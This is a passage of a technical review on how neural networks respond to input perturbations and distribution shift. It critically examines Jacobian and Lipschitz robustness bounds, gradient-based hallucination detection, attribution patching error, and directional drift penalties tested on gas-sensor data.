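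Even without that approximation, the score wouldn't guarantee that the top word stays the same, because its tolerance of 1 is a distance between two lists of probabilities. If the top word starts near probability 1 and loses 0.71 to one other word, the lists are 1.0 apart, and the other word is now far more likely.

The score can also be high when a tiny perturbation could change the top word, because several words are tied. Suppose N words are equally likely and each output vector is at distance D from the average. The norm is then D/√N, so with 10,000 words the score is 100/D, about 70 times higher than with two words.

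Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, show the same pattern. Across 309 varied prompts, the score correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of words the model was choosing between, and at −0.40 with the top word's lead. In 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, the correlation with the lead was 0.62, so the score behaves more as intended there.

Liu and colleagues also tried other prompts for the problem that produced the score of 49,450, a school mathematics question about a man paid for each branch he trims. The model answered the original question correctly, with a score of 8.2. When they added the irrelevant remark that the man works seven days a week, the model answered incorrectly and the score rose to 47.0.

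A true safe radius for the top word is easier to compute than the score. It is the smallest value of (z_top − zⱼ)/‖w_top − wⱼ‖ over all other words j, and no perturbation of the last features h shorter than this can change the top word. The radius covers only changes to h. How far h moves when someone rewords the prompt depends on the rest of the model.

### A gradient test for confident errors

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, perturb a language model at the other end, in the vectors that represent the words of the question. They want to detect false answers that the model gives confidently and consistently, which they call stubborn hallucinations. Their test has four steps:

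1. Let the model answer, and pick out the name or other entity in the answer.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on that entity with respect to the weights of the last transformer block, treating the model's own answer as correct.
3. Add random noise to the question's word vectors and calculate the gradient again.
4. Multiply the length of the first gradient by one minus the cosine between the two gradients. A high score suggests a false answer.

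The test was run on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. When answers were judged by similarity of meaning to the reference answer, the test beat six other methods in all 12 combinations of model and question set, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.97. It came first in only 6 of the 12 when answers were judged by word overlap.

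They also kept only the questions that a model answered consistently, whether correctly or incorrectly. The test again came first in all six comparisons, with values from 0.70 to 0.78. It beat the best alternative by 0.005 to 0.12.

The theory behind the test is a chain of approximations. Liew and colleagues argue that true answers lie in flat regions of the loss and stubborn errors in sharp ones, where a small change to the weights has a large effect. To connect this to noise in the question, they first estimate the change in the hidden features as the Jacobian times the noise. They then construct a change to a weight matrix V that has the same effect as changing its input from h to h + Δh:

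ΔV = VΔh hᵀ/‖h‖².

Multiplying by h confirms that ΔVh = VΔh, so this step is exact for one matrix and one token. For a whole transformer block, the step is another approximation, because the block has several matrices, applies each to many tokens, and has residual connections that bypass them.

Their theorem then bounds the gradient after the noise by the sharpness times the size of the weight change. It assumes that the gradient before the noise is zero, which makes the score zero too, because the score is multiplied by the length of that gradient. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so the gradient in a sharp region can be large but doesn't have to be.

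The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. For 50 true answers and 50 stubborn errors from Llama-3-8B, Liew and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a direct measure of sharpness. This eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.855 with the score and was on average 2.5 times larger for the errors. But sharpness close to the original input probably isn't the whole explanation, because a theory for tiny perturbations doesn't explain why noise a thousand times larger works as well. On one dataset, Llama-2-7B's AUROC was 0.78 with noise of size 0.001, 0.69 with 0.1 and 0.80 with 1.

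Performance depends heavily on which layer the gradients come from. With gradients from the output layer instead of the last block, AUROC on the same dataset fell to between 0.46 and 0.55 across the three models. Liew and colleagues attribute the drop to saturation, since the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is nearly zero for a confident answer. But the same small factor multiplies the last block's gradients, so saturation alone can't explain the difference.

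### Sequences and accumulating changes

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries its features forward as a state. A disturbance at one step can therefore affect every later step. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, bound the total effect by replacing the LSTM with a linear system,

s_t = A s_{t−1} + B x_t,

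where x_t is the input at step t and s_t is the state. They record the states of a trained LSTM and choose the matrices A and B that best predict each state from the previous one. If a shift adds d_t to each input, the change in the linear system's state follows Δs_t = AΔs_{t−1} + Bd_t.

The H∞ norm Γ of this system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a sequence of disturbances, just as the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can amplify a single vector. For example, if the state is one number and each step keeps 90% of it and adds the disturbance, then Γ = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A constant disturbance accumulates to almost ten times its size.

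Suppose the root of the summed squared disturbances is at most α. The expected loss then changes by at most

L(β + G√(τ + 1) · Γ · α),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, G that of the output layer, and τ + 1 the number of recent states the output layer reads. The term β limits how far the correct answers move, so the bound doesn't ignore changes in the labels. This is the version that the paper's appendix proves. The main text has a misplaced bracket that multiplies β by Γα as well.

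The proof also assumes that the disturbance is independent of the input, that both runs start from the same state, and that the linear system is stable, meaning that the effects of past disturbances fade. Most importantly, the bound applies only to the linear system. An LSTM multiplies its features by gates that depend on the input, and the formula has no term for the error of the linear fit, so the result is an estimate for the LSTM.

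Termehchi and colleagues tested the bound on a two-layer LSTM that reads 96 hours of a building's electricity use and predicts the next 24. They added three kinds of disturbance of up to 2.55 kW, and the change in loss never exceeded the bound. This is weak support, because they drew the disturbances at random, or at full size with random signs, and didn't search for the most harmful sequence. Converting the hourly limit on the disturbances to a limit on the whole sequence also multiplies the bound by √96, or about 9.8.

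The linear model seems to capture something useful about the LSTM. Termehchi and colleagues used it to design a correction that feeds the state back into the input. The correction required no retraining and reduced the squared error under shift by 75% for disturbances of fixed size and 59% for disturbances of random size.

### Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

Researchers also perturb features to find out which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. In activation patching, they run the model on two similar prompts, such as prompts with different names. They copy the activation of one component from one run into the other and measure how much a chosen output changes. This gives the true effect, but it takes a separate run for every component.

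Attribution patching uses one gradient to estimate the effect of patching each activation. If M is the chosen output, a is the activation and δ is the difference in a between the two runs being compared, the estimate is ∇M(a)·δ. This is the first-order approximation applied to hidden features, and δ is often too large for it to be accurate.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the true effects for the connections between components. The squared correlation R² was only 0.27, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. The paper interprets this slope as a sign that the estimates are about twice too large, but a weak correlation flattens the line by itself. Dividing the slope by the correlation, √0.27, gives 1.02, so the estimates and the true effects have about the same spread. The errors therefore look more like scatter than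 a general doubling, although the one connection the paper examines closely was clearly overestimated.

When the softmax in attention saturates, gradient estimates can also miss an important component. *AtP* (2024) found many components, especially queries and keys, with large true effects but estimates close to zero. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network corrects this. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001 this is 6.9, almost the same as the lead of 7 in the two-class example.

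In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of attribution patching's error to the layers after the patched component. They wrote the error as ½δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. For individual neurons, the curvature measured by H was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

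The method computes Hδ by differentiating the gradient once more, so the estimate takes about three times as much computation as a single gradient. The size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 or above suggests that the estimate may be unreliable. For large changes, the method splits δ into several steps and corrects each one. With five steps, the error on Llama-3.1-8B fell by up to 82%.

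The two-class example, where a lead of 7 disappears, shows how much each refinement can help:

| Method | Estimated fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 0.006 |
| Gradient and curvature at the start | 0.029 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 0.199 |
| Gradient and curvature, five steps | 0.484 |
| True value | 0.499 |

The reliability score here is 3.5, so it would correctly flag the first estimate. The midpoint gradient gives a much better estimate than the gradient at the start, and *Whose Effect Is It?* also reports that midpoint gradients come close to the true effects in its tests.

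None of these corrections gives a guarantee. Zhang and Wang bound the remainder using the Hessian's rate of change, but they estimate that rate from three points on the path. The resulting bound held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, two smaller language models. Failures are easy to catch in this application because the researcher already has both activations and can run activation patching on any component whose estimate looks doubtful.

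## Does training for small Jacobians reduce the harm of a shift?

Penalising large Jacobians makes a network less sensitive to noise and small adversarial perturbations, often with little loss of accuracy. The results for larger shifts are mixed, because a network that is insensitive in every direction also responds less to changes that should alter its output. Some recent methods therefore reduce sensitivity only in the directions the inputs are likely to move.

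### The penalty and a cheap way to compute it

The usual penalty adds the squared Frobenius norm to the training loss:

E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + λE‖J(x)‖_F²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and both averages run over the training examples. Because this norm measures average sensitivity to small random changes, the penalty suits input noise well.

Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each output, or 1,000 passes for an ImageNet classifier. Hoffman and colleagues replaced these with a random estimate. For a network with C outputs, they draw a random direction v of length 1 in the output space and compute the gradient of the single number v·f(x), which takes one pass. This gradient is Jᵀv, and

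‖J‖_F² = C · E‖Jᵀv‖².

For example, J = diag(3, 1) has a squared norm of 10. If the random direction v makes an angle θ with the first axis, the estimate is 18cos²θ + 2sin²θ, which ranges from 2 to 18 and averages 10. These errors partly cancel over a batch of training images. Hoffman and colleagues found that one random direction per image worked almost as well as the exact calculation.

They compared the penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table gives their results on the MNIST digits.

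| Training | Test accuracy | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 |

Weight decay alone cut the norm by a factor of seven. The Jacobian penalty cut it much further, and the resulting network kept more of its accuracy under random noise and two strong attacks. Hoffman and colleagues report preliminary evidence that all three methods help with the shift from MNIST to USPS digits, so the benefit there isn't specific to penalising the Jacobian.

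### Why a small penalty doesn't imply a small bound

The penalty measures the Jacobian only at the training inputs. Kim and Yang (2024), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, studied infinitely wide networks with smooth units. In this limit, training follows a linear differential equation with an exact solution. If a certain matrix has full rank, as they assume, both parts of the training loss go to zero, so the network fits every label and has a zero Jacobian at every training input.

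A network penalised for large Jacobians at its training inputs still has to change its output between inputs with different labels. Suppose the label is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A straight line fits both with a slope of 1 everywhere. The curve 3x² − 2x³ also fits both, and its slope is zero at the two training inputs, so its penalty is zero. But its slope halfway between them is 1.5, so minimising the penalty has raised the Lipschitz constant by half.

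Real networks have finite width and usually a small λ, so they may not be this extreme. But a low penalty after training is not evidence that K is small over a region. Qin and colleagues also penalised the remainder, which discourages steep parts close to the training inputs.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer. In *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018) used the product bound to limit the risk under the worst shift of a given Wasserstein distance. They suggested keeping each layer's constant at most 1, which stops the product from growing with depth.

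An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, so its constant is exactly 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to obtain layers of this kind:

- Add the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖_F², which is zero when the weight matrix W is orthogonal. Training gets close to zero but seldom reaches it, so the constant is only approximately 1.
- Calculate W from unrestricted parameters θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this gives a rotation whose angle training can change freely.
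- Start with an orthogonal W and turn it slightly at each training step, so that it stays orthogonal.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't by itself make a classifier robust. Dividing every logit by 1,000 divides both the Lipschitz constant and every lead by 1,000, so the certified radii stay the same. *LiST* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between large leads and a small constant. Networks with a constant of 1 therefore need a loss that rewards large leads.

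Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the third method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They also replaced ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike ReLU, this function preserves the vector's length.

Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with additional computer-generated images, was 92.7% accurate. It was correct and certified on 81.7% of test images at a radius of 36/255, far more than the 50% that Entesari and colleagues certified at that radius. At 108/255, or about 0.42, it was correct and certified on 55.8%. But the new camera in the earlier example moves each image by 0.55, which is farther than either radius.

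On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture separately for two radii. Raising the radius about sevenfold, from 36/255 to 1, lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0% and the share of images certified at the training radius from 41.2% to 22.4%. On a standard ImageNet image, a radius of 1 allows a uniform brightness change of about two-thirds of one level out of 255.

A lower Lipschitz constant doesn't always reduce accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks to about 45% accuracy, with Lipschitz bounds of 7,619 and 15.2. The second kept more of its accuracy under attack, and its confidence in the correct class started lower but fell more slowly. But both are weak classifiers, and the same team's language models lost far more accuracy when the bound was tight. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to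 those of convolutional networks.

### What a less sensitive network loses

Some tasks require a steep function. Suppose the correct output rises by 10 between two inputs a distance of 2 apart. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can change its output by at most 2 between them, so it must be wrong by at least 4 at one of the two inputs, however much data it trains on.

Classifiers face a similar limit. If two images with different correct labels are a distance s apart, and a network classifies both correctly, their certified radii can add up to at most s. A network with larger radii must get at least one of them wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered their class according to human labellers. The certified networks' predictions provably stayed the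 same, so they were now wrong. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks less accurate on these images.

Recent measurements also show that the effect on accuracy depends on the task. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a training term that limits the Lipschitz constant raised accuracy on unaltered MNIST images by 0.12 percentage points and lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 2.66. The networks had only three layers, so larger ones might lose less accuracy.

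*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) studied image generators that work by removing noise. Strongly penalizing the network's response in random directions made the images worse, because it also suppressed the response in directions the network needed. A different term strengthened the response in directions useful for reconstructing the image, which improved the results. The best generator combined this term with a penalty on random directions. Whether a larger Jacobian helped therefore depended on the direction.

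*Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) points out that high sensitivity helps one part of the system detect faults in the network's inputs but makes another part's corrections less stable.

*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) added a Jacobian penalty to networks that learn to predict how a simulated robot's surroundings respond to its actions. The penalised networks did better with disturbed camera images and under most changes to the simulated physics. Changes to the physics are closer to a real shift than pixel noise is, though all the tests were in simulation.

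### Penalising only some directions

If the harmful directions are known, a penalty can target the Jacobian along only those directions. The idea dates from Tangent Prop, which Simard and colleagues introduced in 1991 to make networks insensitive to chosen transformations of the input.

Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, analyses a simple linear case. Suppose training without a penalty would give a linear network the weights v. Adding a penalty λwᵀΣw, where the matrix Σ determines which directions it covers, changes the weights to

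w = (I + 2λΣ)⁻¹v.

Let v = (1, 1), where the first input carries information about the label and the second only picks up a disturbance. With λ = ½, an isotropic penalty (Σ = I), which treats all directions equally, halves both weights. A penalty on the second input alone gives (1, ½), which keeps the useful weight. A penalty on the first alone gives (½, 1), and increasing λ then shrinks the useful weight toward zero while the harmful one stays at 1.

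Rajput recommends the isotropic penalty as the default when the directions are unknown, because in this model it always reduces the effect of the disturbance. That is true, but setting every weight to zero would reduce the effect even more. The theorem covers only how far the output moves under the disturbance, not how well the network does its task. Rajput does warn that too large a λ can lower accuracy.

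Rajput added strong noise to clothing images in 16 known directions and prevented the network from using chosen directions at all. Accuracy on the noisy images was 39.9% with no directions removed, 44.1% with the wrong ones removed and 75.8% with the right ones removed. An isotropic version reached 65.5%. Ordinary penalties shrink sensitivity without eliminating it, and with them the right and wrong directions sometimes gave similar results.

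On each of the 15 main measurements, across seven fields, some form of penalty did better than training without one. But the form varied by task, and only three of the 15 used the isotropic default. Other robust training methods did better than the penalty in some comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a penalised network and an adversarially trained one were each more accurate than the other on the kind of change they were trained for. With random noise, the penalised network was 73.8% accurate and the adversarially trained one 62.2%. Under a deliberate attack, the figures were 16.6% and 44.6%, and on unaltered images they were 81.0% and 64.7%.

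*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) applies a directional penalty to the hidden features that carry misleading clues, such as the sex of the person in the hair-colour task. Even a small penalty improved results on shifted data.

### A bound for inputs that drift over time

Landers derives a directional penalty from the earlier bound on how much the risk r varies while a fixed network is in use. The main theorem is the version without the label term. Over a deployment of length T, it gives

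variance of r over time ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖² dt.

Here X_t is the input at time t, Ẋ_t is its velocity, and β limits how fast the loss can change relative to the output. Landers calls the variance on the left the volatility. The proof has three steps:

1. Write r(t) minus its average as a sum of waves cos(kπt/T), with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Taking the derivative multiplies the size of each wave by kπ/T, which is at least π/T. The variance is therefore at most (T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ r′(t)² dt.
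2. Let g(x) be the expected loss at x. By the chain rule, r′(t) is the average of ∇g(X_t)·Ẋ_t.
3. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and |∇g(X_t)·Ẋ_t| is at most β‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖ by assumption. Substituting both into the first step gives the theorem.

The theorem requires inputs to move continuously and with finite average squared speed, which excludes a sudden jump such as the replacement of a sensor. The chain rule must also hold along the inputs' paths. A ReLU network meets this condition if the inputs spend almost no time exactly on the borders between linear regions.

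The third assumption, the inequality with β, is the most restrictive. It holds when the loss changes only because the output changes. For two classes, a fixed label and cross-entropy loss, β is 1. The inequality can fail when the label probabilities change along the path.

The bound can be fairly tight. Suppose β = 1 and the output changes at a constant rate of 1 for one unit of time. The bound on the variance is 1/π², or 0.101. If the risk rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that time, its variance is 1/12, or 0.083. The bound becomes much looser if the inputs fluctuate, because every movement back and forth adds to the integral.

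A small variance also doesn't mean the risk is low, since a network that ignores its input can have a constant but high risk.

### From the bound to a penalty

The bound contains the Jacobian only through JẊ_t, so sensitivity in directions in which the inputs don't move has no effect on it. Suppose most of the drift stays within k directions. Let V be a matrix whose columns are these directions, all at right angles and of length 1. The velocity is then Va_t + ρ_t, where a_t gives the speeds along the k directions and ρ_t is the rest of the movement. Therefore

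‖JẊ_t‖² ≤ 2‖JV‖_F²‖a_t‖² + 2‖Jρ_t‖².

Training can't change the velocities, but it can reduce the Jacobian. If ρ_t is small, the factor to reduce is ‖JV‖_F², which gives the training objective

E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + λE‖J(x)V‖_F².

When the estimated directions may be incomplete, Landers adds a second, weaker penalty on the Jacobian in all the remaining directions. Giving both penalties the same weight produces the ordinary isotropic penalty. None of these penalties guarantees a small bound, because training measures the Jacobian at the available inputs, while the theorem's bound depends on the Jacobian at future inputs.

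Landers first tested this on a synthetic problem with two inputs. Both help predict the label during training, but the second drifts afterwards. The table gives averages over 20 runs at each penalty weight.

| Training | Volatility | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00325 | 0.189 |
| Isotropic penalty | 0.00043 | 0.172 |
| Directional penalty | 0.00024 | 0.136 |

A 20° error in the estimated direction raised the volatility only 1.39-fold, but penalising a direction at right angles to the drift raised it 29.6-fold. Multiplying the average in the table by 29.6 gives about 0.007, roughly twice the volatility of standard training. This is probably because the penalty suppressed the stable input, so the network relied more on the drifting one.

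### The gas-sensor study

Landers's main test uses measurements from 16 gas sensors, collected in ten batches over three years. Each sensor provides eight numbers, so the network has 128 inputs, and it has to recognise five gases. Landers trained the network on batches 1 and 2, used batches 3 to 5 to choose the penalty weights, and kept batches 6 to 10 for the final test.

The drift directions came from batches 1 to 5. Landers first removed the part of each reading that the gas and its concentration could explain, then calculated the change in the average remainder from each batch to the next. Five batches give four changes, and V consists of the four directions they span.

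The table averages ten training runs with different random seeds. Accuracy is the average of the five gases' accuracies, and volatility is the variance of the cross-entropy across the five test batches. Both mixed penalties are stronger along the drift than in other directions. Landers chose the first because it had the lowest cross-entropy on batches 3 to 5, and the second because it had the lowest volatility among settings with at least 90% accuracy on those batches.

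| Training | Cross-entropy | Volatility | Cross-entropy, last batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.151 | 0.646 | 3.010 | 0.576 |
| Directional | 1.244 | 0.340 | 1.950 | 0.680 |
| Isotropic | 1.267 | 0.021 | 1.139 | 0.503 |
| Mixed, lowest cross-entropy | 0.987 | 0.179 | 1.493 | 0.660 |
| Mixed, lowest volatility | 0.968 | 0.043 | 1.085 | 0.600 |

The directional penalty raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. The isotropic penalty gave the lowest volatility but lowered accuracy by seven points, so volatility alone is a poor target. The first mixed penalty had lower cross-entropy and volatility than the purely directional one in all ten runs, but its accuracy was two points lower.

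That network recognised only 7.3% of the acetaldehyde samples, fewer than random guessing would, a serious weakness that the averages do not show. The second mixed penalty raised this to 37.2%.

Part of the fall in cross-entropy probably comes from lower confidence. Giving each of the five gases a probability of 20% would produce a cross-entropy of ln 5, or 1.609. The standard network's cross-entropy was higher than this even though it was right more than half the time, so its mistakes must have been very confident. A smaller Jacobian tends to keep the logits closer together, which reduces the loss from mistakes without correcting them. The isotropic penalty lowered cross-entropy but increased the number of mistakes. Lower confidence alone can't explain the directional network's higher accuracy.

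As a control, Landers penalised ten random sets of four directions. The average cross-entropy was 2.117 and the average accuracy 0.574, almost the same as with standard training, so penalising just any four directions is not enough. But four random directions out of 128 contain on average only 3% of the squared length of any movement, so the control was unlikely to have much effect. A harder test would use directions in which the readings vary a lot for reasons other than drift.

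The comparison with standard training also gives the penalty an advantage. The study estimated V using the gas labels and concentrations from batches 3 to 5, but didn't use those batches to train the standard network's weights. Someone with that data could train on all five batches, and the study doesn't include this comparison.

The study is small, with a single author, one sensor array and a network with two hidden layers. The ten runs measure how much the results depend on the random seed. They can't show whether the method would work as well for a different kind of drift.

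### When the direction has to be guessed

In Landers's second field test, a network predicts carbon monoxide levels in an Italian city from five gas sensors and the weather. The network trained on 12 weeks of readings and then stayed fixed for 20 two-week periods. Landers estimated two drift directions twice, once using data from the test period and once using only earlier data.

| Penalised directions | Squared error | Volatility | Runs with lower error than standard | Runs with lower volatility |
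|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 0.449 | 0.073 | – | – |
| Estimated with hindsight | 0.432 | 0.069 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Estimated in advance | 0.445 | 0.074 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Random | 0.460 | 0.079 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

When the directions were estimated in advance, the error fell by only 1% and the volatility rose slightly. An isotropic penalty, which needs no estimate of the drift, gave an error of 0.415, lower than any of these.

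The data used for the estimate also mattered. When Landers included weather readings as well as sensor readings, the penalty lowered the error in only four of ten runs, even with hindsight. Weather changes are part of the drift, but the network may need to respond to them.

The task in a third test is to predict electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, from the weather and the calendar. Using directions estimated in advance reduced the average squared error by 36%, with improvements in eight of ten runs, but using two random directions reduced it by 37%, with improvements in nine.
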